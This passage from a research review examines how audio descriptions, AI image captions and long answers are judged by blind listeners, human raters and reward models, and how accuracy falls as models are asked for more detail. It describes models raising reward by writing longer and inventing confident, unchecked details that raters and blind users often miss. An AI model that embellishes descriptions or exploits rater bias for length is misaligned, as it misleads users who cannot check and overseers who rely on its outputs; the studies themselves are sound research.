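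Ramos Caro (2016), in *Testing audio narration*, compared the emotional effects of objective and subjective descriptions of 15 film scenes meant to provoke disgust, fear or sadness. The subjective descriptions contained metaphors, inferences and evaluations. She gave sighted and unsighted participants questionnaires and measured their heart rates. The subjective version had a stronger effect for fear and especially for sadness, but the two versions did not differ significantly for disgust.

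Bardini (2020), in *Film language, film emotions and the experience of blind and partially sighted*, controlled the scripts more closely. She and a professional describer prepared three scripts for *Nuit Blanche*, a short film without dialogue. In the film, a man and a woman exchange a glance across a street and walk towards each other in slow motion. She walks through a window, and he walks into the path of a car. The conventional script reports the images, the cinematic one adds camera movements and some interpretation, and the narrative one retells the film as a story. The scripts have similar lengths (388, 427 and 400 words), and Bardini kept the voice and delivery as similar as she could.

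Fifteen Catalan listeners heard each version. At the climax, both interpretative scripts evoked significantly more joy than the conventional one. Listeners also felt that these scripts gave them better access to the film's emotional side. But the choice of script made no significant difference to their interest in the film, their enjoyment of it, or how well they felt able to understand it. Only two of the eleven comparisons that Bardini sets out item by item were significant, and associations of blind people formed the groups by availability rather than at random. The results are therefore modest evidence that interpretation makes a description more moving. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the narrative script was only 12 words longer than the conventional one.

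### Scripts that differ in more than style

Fifty visually impaired people in Lanzhou, in north-west China, heard two clips from *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, one with an objective British script translated into Chinese and the other with a Chinese script that comments freely on the characters' feelings. The same synthetic voice read both. Forty of the 50 preferred the Chinese script. On five-point scales, it scored 3.97 for engagement against 3.38 for the British one, and 3.99 against 3.17 for the sense of physical space. Listeners also reported less confusion with it.

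However, the two scripts differ on facts. In a hotel lobby at night, Elizabeth is reading a magazine in the British script and a book in the Chinese one. When Daisy returns to Benjamin, the British script describes her as "dressed in black", while the Chinese script puts her in a black saree. Unless the translation introduced these differences, at least one script is wrong about what Elizabeth is reading. The scripts also differ in what they include. As Benjamin and Daisy sail along the coast, the British script describes a space rocket rising on the horizon. The corresponding Chinese passage leaves out the rocket and says that the couple love each other with boundless passion.

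Listeners may therefore have responded to the emotional tone, the additional explanation of the plot, or Chinese prose written for a Chinese audience. None of the questions tested whether they knew what Elizabeth was reading or what Daisy was wearing. The questions closest to accuracy were whether the scenes seemed natural and the content believable, but a listener could believe a description of a saree whether or not there was one in the film.

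Other experiments also change style and content together. Ramos Caro's subjective version used metaphors, which need not add a factual claim, but also inferences, which always do. In Bardini's conventional script, the couple walk among pieces of glass that "reflect light". In both interpretative scripts, the glass shines "like sparks", which is more vivid but reports the same fact. The couple also walk "decidedly" in those scripts, which is a claim about their state of mind. Either change could have caused the listeners' joy, so even this fairly careful experiment doesn't isolate the effect of vivid wording.

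### Whether listeners understand more

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) did test comprehension, in *A pilot study on the availability and reception of audio description*. Their 26 participants, also from Lanzhou, included 15 school students. In the study's clip from *Waterloo Bridge*, a soldier named Roy waits at a station for his fiancée, Mara, after his orders change on the night before their wedding. The existing Chinese description explains that Mara is giving up a performance to say goodbye, and ends by saying that the lovers' hearts are full of sadness. The researchers wrote a second version without most of these comments.

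After hearing one version, participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as why Roy keeps looking around and how he feels. Those who heard the subjective version averaged 3.21 correct answers, and those who heard the objective version averaged 3.17. Everyone then heard the other version, and 69% said they preferred the subjective one. Many of them said it made the film easier to follow, although the two groups' scores were nearly equal. People who preferred the objective version complained that the subjective one gave away too much or told them things they could find out for themselves.

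The test was weak. Only about 13 people heard each version first, so it could have missed a difference of nearly a whole question. The "objective" script also said that Roy looked around "anxiously" and that sadness filled Mara's eyes, so it gave away some of the answers too.

In the same study, participants listened to a complete film, *Son of the Stars*, with its existing description, and then answered ten questions about its plot and characters. They averaged 4.76 correct answers but rated their satisfaction with the description 4.40 out of 5. Some explained that it saved them from asking other people what was happening, and three had never heard a described film before. Bardini quotes the researcher Cabeza-Cáceres, who noticed that many listeners consider the information in a description good in itself because they have nothing to compare it with.

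According to Yang and colleagues, describers in mainland China commonly over-interpret, reveal the plot in advance and speculate about characters. The participants welcomed this, and 73% thought it necessary to tell the story at the start of the film. These answers are reasonable evidence of what the participants liked, but much weaker evidence that over-interpretation helps people understand a film, and no evidence that the speculation is correct.

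Some evidence suggests that spelling things out helps listeners. Ramos and Rojo, in *Analysing the AD process*, summarise a 2013 experiment in which Cabeza-Cáceres varied the speed, intonation and explicitness of descriptions. Slower and more explicit descriptions improved comprehension, while intonation had no effect. Each version had only ten listeners, but the result fits the British regulator's old argument that listeners may not have time to work out what narrowed eyes mean. The improvement doesn't justify guessing, because a description can be both explicit and accurate.

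### The trouble with asking about objectivity

Chmiel and Mazur found, in *AD reception research*, that asking blind people how much interpretation they want works badly. In a pilot study in Poland, they interviewed 18 viewers after screenings of described films and asked whether various phrases were "subjective interpretation". Most (62%) said "sexy brunettes" was, but only 46% said the same of "attractive singer", 38% of "worried Stefan" and 23% of "elegantly dresses", though the American codes would probably reject all four.

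Some of the viewers, who knew nothing of the professional debate, found the question confusing and weren't sure how to answer. The percentages also fit 13 answers, not 18. If only 13 people answered, one person could change a percentage by nearly eight points.

For their main study, Chmiel and Mazur therefore stopped asking about subjectivity and had people choose between phrases, such as "an attractive singer" and "a long-legged singer in a miniskirt". People can answer this more easily, but their answers are harder to interpret because the second phrase includes two details that the first does not. Someone who chooses it may want objectivity or may just want to know what the singer looks like.

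Chmiel and Mazur also concluded that preferences alone were not enough, so they added comprehension questions. In one clip, a woman called Sabina stands in a lift after meeting a man who has saved her from muggers. Some participants heard that she "has dreamy eyes", and others heard that her pupils are dilated and she squints. The interviewer then asked what her facial expression was. Each participant heard only one version, because hearing a first version would influence their answer about a second. Chmiel and Mazur warn that such questions partly test memory, and that some people find interviews too stressful to concentrate.

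"Dreamy eyes" contains the expected answer, so a listener who gives it may only be repeating the describer. If the describer had misread Sabina's face, the listener would have learned the mistake just as easily. Someone therefore has to check the description against the film before a comprehension test can show whether listeners' beliefs about the film are true.

### Whether creative describers are less accurate

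Listeners' taste for interpretation would be more worrying if creative describers made more mistakes. Ramos and Rojo investigated this with ten professional describers in Spain. The describers first took a creativity test, writing as many questions as they could about an illustration in four minutes. They then had an hour to describe four poetic film scenes, from *The Tree of Life*, *Melancholia*, *Pina* and *The Great Beauty*. Two reviewers counted the errors, inferences, metaphors, evaluations, loaded words and references to emotions in each script.

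More creative describers were neither more nor less subjective. They made fewer style errors, such as needless repetition, but creativity was not related to any other kind of error. Ramos and Rojo do not compare subjectivity with errors directly, but the correlation between the two, calculated from the study's raw counts, is close to zero across the ten describers.

Ramos and Rojo therefore give no reason to think that creative describers lose accuracy, but ten describers are too few to rule it out. They also count omissions, grammar mistakes and excessive description as errors, and they don't separate false statements from other inadequate ones. Their most telling result may be that all ten describers said they had tried to be objective, yet the number of subjective elements in their scripts ranged from 4 to 48.

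These describers could watch each scene again before choosing a phrase. A describer who has seen glass glittering in the light can write that it shines like sparks without inventing anything. Some have even better sources. Bardini reports that the Polish researcher Szarkowska developed a style that draws on a film's screenplay and interviews with its director, and tried it on Pedro Almodóvar's *Volver*. Many listeners liked the vivid result and felt it helped them understand the characters' motives. Bardini warns that interpretative description takes professionalism to give the audience an informed interpretation and not the describer's personal one.

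Listeners who prefer an interpretation by someone who knows the film would not necessarily welcome a guess by a vision-language model. A model describing a single photograph usually has no screenplay to consult, and it may misread the photograph. Research on automatic descriptions suggests that listeners often wouldn't recognise a guess as one, so they couldn't object to it.

### Making sense of a wrong caption

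In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with automatic captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that captions would sometimes be wrong, and many captions began with a phrase such as "I am not really confident, but I think".

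In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were over. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the picture would fit the tweet if the man on the skateboard were older. She had said earlier that she trusted captions only about half the time and usually checked with her daughter before sharing a picture, but she said she would probably have retweeted this one. Another tweet linked to an article about attitudes to gay people in Italy, with a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's *David*. The caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

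In both cases the listener made a false caption fit by adding an unsupported detail of their own. So one invented claim can lead to further false beliefs. The expressions of doubt did little to prevent this. Participants noticed them and sometimes laughed at them, but still tried to explain the mismatch before considering that the caption might be wrong.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of such warnings in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. When a caption did not fit its tweet, wording that stressed the chance of error made people more likely to blame the caption, whereas wording that stressed the chance of being right led them to assume that the caption had left something out. Well-worded expressions of doubt can help, but confabulated details come without them.

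Some people blame themselves when a description goes wrong. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who use current AI tools. One explained bad descriptions as "garbage in, garbage out", assuming that she had held the camera too close or had poor light. She is often right, but this assumption may lead her to take another photograph when she ought to doubt the model. Others had found ways to check. One scans the barcode on a tin before asking what the tin contains, and another takes three or four pictures from different angles and trusts an answer if it keeps recurring. For money or documents, one participant switches to a human volunteer if the AI behaves strangely.

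### How many errors people find

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how well such checking works. They sent a phone with an object recognition app and 15 grocery products, including both Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The participants photographed the products, listened to the app's answers and tried to say which were wrong. On average they found only half of the errors, though some had said in interviews beforehand that they had no difficulty spotting mistakes. When they repeated the task, they decided faster but did not find significantly more of the errors.

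These were fairly good conditions for checking. The participants knew which 15 products were in the set, could pick each one up, and could photograph it again from another side. Someone who hears a description of a stranger's photograph can do none of this, so they can't check, for example, whether the pavement behind the woman at the bus stop is wet.

One half is also the detection rate at which the break-even rule from the first section stops discouraging doubtful claims, if gains and penalties are equal. This is only an illustration, because the participants were not judging outputs to train a model.

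### Comparing several descriptions

Several descriptions of an image may be easier to check than one, because a claim in one that conflicts with another is suspect. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions. The researchers chose nine difficult images, including a map, a medicine bottle and a chart of references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each described every image three times.

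Each participant got a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a merged text with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed for the rest. They had four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, whether incorrect, speculative or merely an opinion. They then rated how reliable the material seemed.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
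|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims rightly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged far more claims when they could compare descriptions, and general suspicion doesn't explain the increase. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 22% of the flags were mistaken with a single description, 20% with the list and 12.5% with the merged text. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find, and the counts don't show what share of the errors they caught. The models are also old, and their error counts are a poor guide to current systems.

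Participants in the two comparison conditions based nearly all their flags on inconsistencies between descriptions, which are a useful but imperfect signal. Only some descriptions of the map mentioned Romania, and one participant flagged that claim although it was correct. Listeners could also accept a false claim, because models with similar training may make the same error. If all nine descriptions said that the woman's bus was late, a listener would probably believe it, though they would have reason to doubt it if only one did.

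The participants' reasons for distrusting a *single* description are more relevant to whether a preference for detail could encourage invention. They flagged only 24 claims, 13 for lack of detail and 5 for tentative or suggestive language. One participant considered the description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it did not use words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

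Detail and confidence don't show that a claim is true, though it is understandable to rely on them when there is nothing else to go by. A description of a medicine bottle is less useful if it leaves out the dose. But judged by detail and confidence alone, the embellished description of the bus stop would seem more trustworthy than the brief one, because it includes a red coat, an empty bench and a wet pavement, and states without a "perhaps" that the bus is late.

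Blind users don't always want more detail. One woman interviewed by Sakib and colleagues complained that AI tools describe the whole scene when she has asked about one item: "I don't need to know there's a table there." Another interviewee wanted a short description first, with a button to ask for more. But one participant in the study by Chen and colleagues, who had expected to want something "short and sweet" every time, decided after comparing several descriptions that this was too short.

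## What raters and reward models favour

Unlike blind listeners, the people who judge outputs for training can usually compare a description with the picture, or at least look a fact up, so they could in principle penalise invented detail. Studies since 2023 suggest that they often miss errors, and that length, confidence and apparent completeness sway them. Nearly all of these studies concern written answers rather than image descriptions, and none varies vividness alone.

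### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many mistakes people find in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers, and cautious and unsure in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes refusals.

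| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported an error in about one in 45 assertive answers, while the researchers found one in about one in four. That gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the differences between answer types in the researchers' own counts, which are uncertain because they checked only about 60 answers of each kind.

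Models state invented details without any sign of doubt, and on this evidence raters are less likely to question them, although assertiveness and detail are different things.

Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups of raters score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this alone doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher quality scores.

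Crowdworkers may miss errors because they lack the knowledge to find them. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions from web pages. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Crowdworkers cared more than experts about both specific details and conciseness, so they didn't simply want longer answers.

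This comparison probably overstates the difference. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality.

### Long and wrong against short and right

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how raters weigh length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words or about 50, with or without deliberate errors. Minor errors were mostly wrong numbers and made-up names, such as a meditation teacher called John Zen. Major errors included harmful advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowdworkers, two language models and a group of 20 people with at least a master's degree then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about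 64%.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowdworkers rated even long answers with major errors above short correct ones, though the 55-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 58%. The other judges all rated the short correct answers higher. But both language models rated long answers with several minor errors well above short correct ones, and the experts rated the two about equally.

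The minor errors are the closest thing to embellishment in this experiment, and a long answer with one such error lost only 17 to 67 points, depending on the judge. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 to 386 points. Some of that penalty is reasonable, because a short answer leaves out useful information. Even so, a model scored by these judgements would do better to write a full answer with one invented name than a brief answer with none.

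Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, even when it had identified factual errors in the long answer.

### Later studies of raters

These experiments used old models, and current models' errors are often subtler. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers and tried to leave the style unchanged. Annotators called a tie 18% of the time. Otherwise they picked the more accurate answer in about 77% of cases, which is better than chance. Across all comparisons, they picked the more accurate answer about 63% of the time and the less accurate one about 19%.

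Clinicians rarely choose an answer they consider less accurate. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between answers to medical questions. The chosen answers tended to be longer. In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians rated their chosen answer less accurate than the alternative in only 2.1% of cases, equally accurate in about 37%, and more accurate in the remaining 61%.

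Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the 39% of choices in which the winner had no advantage in accuracy, but in many of these ties both answers may have been accurate. The 2.1% is good evidence that clinicians penalise the errors they notice. It can't show how many they overlook, because the same person chose the answer and scored its accuracy. An invented detail that the clinician didn't notice would not lower the accuracy score or make the answer less likely to be chosen.

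Lawyers also favoured length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers preferred the version meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. Because the better versions were usually longer, the researchers regenerated the weaker version in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and lawyers judged them again. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the best version as much as being shorter hurts it. A longer legal analysis may also be better because it covers more exceptions, so the figure is not a pure measure of bias.

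Citations look like evidence, so they are a useful test of whether people check details. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that search the web, found that citations irrelevant to a claim helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, although they too favoured longer answers. Readers can see a mismatch with the list on the page, but they have to open a source to learn that it is irrelevant. Raters' choices may therefore depend as much on how easy an error is to see as on how much they care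 about accuracy.

Raters can also miss an error because they never read it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked annotators' mouse movements over the text, found that they often decide before finishing an answer. They skipped about 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose, mostly towards the end. Raters would then be less likely to notice an invention in the last sentence of a long description than one in the first.

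### Why detail persuades

Psychologists studied the appeal of detail long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% of people chose the longer statement.

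This is the *conjunction fallacy*. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be the more probable one. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which is never greater than P(A). Suppose there is a 95% chance that the woman at the bus stop is checking the time and, if she is, a 30% chance that her bus is late. The chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. Yet the longer story can seem more likely because the late bus explains why she is looking at her watch.

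Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was *not* a feminist. The error became less common when Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading, but it did not disappear.

Detail can also make its source seem more reliable. In a 1989 study, Bell and Loftus gave mock jurors summaries of a robbery and murder trial and varied how much trivial detail the eyewitnesses recalled. The detail influenced judgements of guilt even when it had nothing to do with the culprit. The jurors probably took a memory for small things as a sign of a good memory in general. This inference is somewhat reasonable for human witnesses, who usually have to notice a trivial detail to report it. It works poorly for a language model, which can produce a plausible detail whether or not the image contains it.

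In 1995, Yaniv and Foster found that people often prefer a narrow estimate of a quantity that just misses the true value to a wide range that contains it. This preference is partly reasonable, since a range can be so wide that it is certain to be right but useless. People want estimates to be informative as well as accurate, and will give up some accuracy to get that. A rater could similarly prefer "parsley" to "herbs" in a description, even though "parsley" is more likely to be wrong.

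None of these experiments involved AI outputs. They suggest why raters might favour detail, but they don't measure how strongly detail affects the choices used in training.

### What reward models learn from the choices

A slight tendency to favour longer answers in preference data can become a strong one in a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three sets of preference data: human ratings of WebGPT answers, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and artificially generated dialogues. The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs respectively. But the scores of reward models trained on these data correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

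The researchers then trained language models against these reward models. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the outputs into bands of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. Improvement within the bands accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from writing longer answers. On Stack Exchange, the model's answers were already close to the length limit before this training, so it had less room to increase its reward by lengthening them.

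Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Model judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the reward model.

The judges were responding to more than length, though. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer on average than answers from the model trained with the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, taught the model to write more descriptively. They didn't check the facts in the added text, so this is evidence about what the reward favours, not about whether the models invented more.

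Reward models don't always favour specific detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list. It compared the preferences of four reward models and three model judges with the majority view of three people on each pair of answers. Across all five features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. The reward models favoured vague and technical versions much more than people did, and so disagreed with them more than half the time on each of those two features.

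In this experiment, a vague answer makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For instance, it says that exercise "supports health" and "enhances well-being", while the original answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. Such an answer also seems to cover a lot. A reward model that prefers vague answers would encourage empty descriptions more than invented ones.

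The part of the experiment on length is harder to interpret. The rewriting was meant to add redundant phrases, but the published example also adds new claims about jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a fall in the stress hormone cortisol. A preference for the longer version could therefore be due to the extra words or the new claims.

How well a reward model finds errors in long text also depends on its type. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and put similar but true statements at the same points in a competing copy. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, generally picked the true version less often as the answers grew longer, even though longer answers contained more errors to find, at about one per thousand tokens. It did worst with errors in the middle.

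A smaller Skywork reward model, which outputs only a score, was less affected by length. It was most accurate when the error came near the end, where human readers skip the most words. Huang and colleagues tested only two models, and GPT-4o is now old, so current judges may do considerably better.

### What the instructions ask for

Some judges favour detail because they are told to. Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 and Claude-1 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and "level of detail". They took this prompt from earlier work and acknowledge that it makes a preference for longer answers unsurprising. The original evaluations of Vicuna, an open chatbot released in 2023, and LLaVA, an early vision-language model, used nearly the same list. LLaVA's judge was a text-only version of GPT-4 that received written information about each image, not the image itself. It could reward a detail that the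 written information didn't mention, but couldn't check it.

A single overall score also lets detail compensate for errors. Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, GPT-4 rated short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier order. Crowdworkers still rated the long answers with errors higher on accuracy, at 1036 against 963. Separate questions help only if the judge knows enough to find the errors.

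More recent evaluations often use criteria written for each task instead of one fixed list. In *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each non-mathematical question and scored answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the resulting preferences. For the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*, legal experts wrote scoring guides that deduct points for hallucinations. Such criteria can reward the details a task needs rather than detail in general.

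Scoring guides aren't automatically better than direct comparison for identifying good work. Lawyers ranked the intended higher-quality version first 54.2% of the time when they used the guides, and 66.9% of the time when they simply compared two versions. The intended quality levels differed in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness, so this doesn't show which method is better for catching invented facts.

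### Correcting for length without losing useful detail

Developers can remove some of the advantage of length statistically. One common method adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ + γ·ΔL))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' hidden scores, ΔL is the difference in length on some standard scale, and γ is the estimated effect of length. Setting ΔL to zero then predicts who would win if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chatbots, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models, both introduced corrections of this general kind in 2024.

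The estimated effect of length varies with the setting. *SciArena* reports a γ of 0.141 for its own users, against 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena, which covers questions about images, and 0.33 for *Search Arena*. If two answers are otherwise equal and differ by one unit of length, the longer one has a 54%, 56%, 57% or 58% chance of winning, respectively. The advantage is modest in any one comparison, but training combines thousands of comparisons.

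Developers can also change a reward model's training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the trained model's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and model judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model predicted human choices barely better than chance, and on the dialogues its scores remained strongly correlated with length. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples in which the long, vague or jargon-filled answer loses. This reduced the reward model's disagreement with people over vagueness by 22.8 percentage points, but reduced their disagreement over length by only 3.4.

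All these corrections risk removing something people value. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues cited completeness as decisive twice as often as crowdworkers did. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three "surface" features, but a doctor has good reason to want a clear and complete answer. The preferred answers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark average 3,208 tokens, against 2,741 for the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that longer answers often contain more useful information. That may be true, but language models chose most of the preferred answers, so the benchmark can't separate usefulness from the models' own bias towards length.

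Correcting for length also doesn't distinguish true details from invented ones. The long description of the bus stop that includes only visible details has 33 words. The embellished one leaves out the grey bag, adds the late bus, and has 28. Adjusting for length would therefore slightly favour the embellished description, with its late bus and wet pavement.

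## What happens to accuracy when a model is asked for more detail

Raters and reward models often score longer answers higher. If a smaller share of the claims in longer answers is true, training on those scores could make a model invent more, even if no rater or reward model ever scored an answer higher for an invented detail. Researchers can test whether longer answers are less accurate without preference data, by getting the same model to write more and checking what it adds. Accuracy falls modestly for written answers. It falls much more for some vision-language models, although the most common measure of their errors overstates the problem.

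### Biographies at five lengths

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some much more obscure than others, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Boston Tea Party and the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. They always told the model to be comprehensive and detailed but to include only accurate facts.

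An automatic checker split each answer into individual claims and compared each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support a claim, the checker searched Google. Claims that neither source supported counted as errors. On a sample of 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

Precision fell from about 94.5% in the 100-word biographies to 90.5% in the 500-word ones. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but the longer answers also contain more claims. The table shows the resulting number of errors if we assume, for illustration, that GPT-4o makes 20 claims per 100 words at every length.

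| Subject | Words | Precision | Claims (assumed) | Errors implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 94.5% | 20 | 1.1 |
| People | 200 | 92.2% | 40 | 3.1 |
| People | 500 | 90.5% | 100 | 9.5 |
| Other subjects | 100 | 98.1% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Other subjects | 500 | 96.9% | 100 | 3.1 |

For both kinds of subject, a text five times as long has more than eight times as many errors, whereas at constant precision it would have only five times as many. The eightfold increase doesn't depend on the figure of 20 claims, as long as the density of claims is the same at every length. When Zhao and colleagues set no length, GPT-4o made about 60 claims after the first sentence of a biography, with a precision of 90.8%, so a typical biography contained five or six errors.

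The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable the added text is. If we treat a 500-word biography as a 100-word one with 80 more claims, about 10.5% of the added claims are errors, compared with 5.5% of the original ones. Most of the increase happens early, with an error rate of about 10% in the second hundred words and about 11% in the three hundred after that. These figures are approximations because GPT-4o writes each biography afresh instead of extending a shorter one. But a separate measurement shows the same pattern, with precision falling from 97% in the first sentence of a biography to 92% in the second.

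Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the checker, which counts a claim as an error if it can't find support for it. Longer biographies probably include more obscure facts that are true but hard to verify. The experiment also tested only one model, now an old one, and gave it no choice about length. A model that could stop when it ran out of good material might do better.

### Why later claims are less reliable

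One explanation is that a model builds on its earlier errors. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography as supported or unsupported and measured how strongly errors correlated with later errors in the same text. The correlation was only about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. For two other models, the correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.10 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.18 (Llama 3.1 8B).

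They also planted errors by changing a small fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as a date or a city, and having GPT-4o write the rest. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the second sentence only fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over all the text after the first sentence, precision rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In one case the altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, and GPT-4o then described his show on a Cleveland station. However, the planted errors were deliberately minor, and confusing two people with the same name in the first sentence might cause many more errors in the rest of the text.

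Another possibility is that models become less accurate because they have more text to keep track of. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths, then write 200 words about the person's career. They measured precision only in the career section, where it was 92.5% after 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the opening covered personal life instead, precision in the career section rose slightly as the opening got longer.

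Zhao and colleagues favour *facts exhaustion* as the explanation. A model can fill a short answer with the facts it is most likely to get right, but for a long one it has to use less certain material. They compared 400 words by GPT-4o on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics. For early life and personal life, precision was 82.5% when each answer covered one topic and 85.4% when it covered both. For early life and career, the figures were 86.0% and 88.3%. All the answers were about the same length, so total length can't explain the difference, but GPT-4o had to say more about each topic when an answer covered only one.

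This is good evidence for exhaustion, although it is indirect because the researchers could not inspect what GPT-4o knew. One of their examples suggests that asking for more text can also make the model get a fact wrong that it gets right in a short answer. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his term as a chief justice from February 2010. The 200-, 300- and 400-word versions say 2009, which Zhao and colleagues identify as an error, and the 500-word version returns to February 2010. GPT-4o hadn't run out of facts about this appointment, since the shortest version already gave the correct date.

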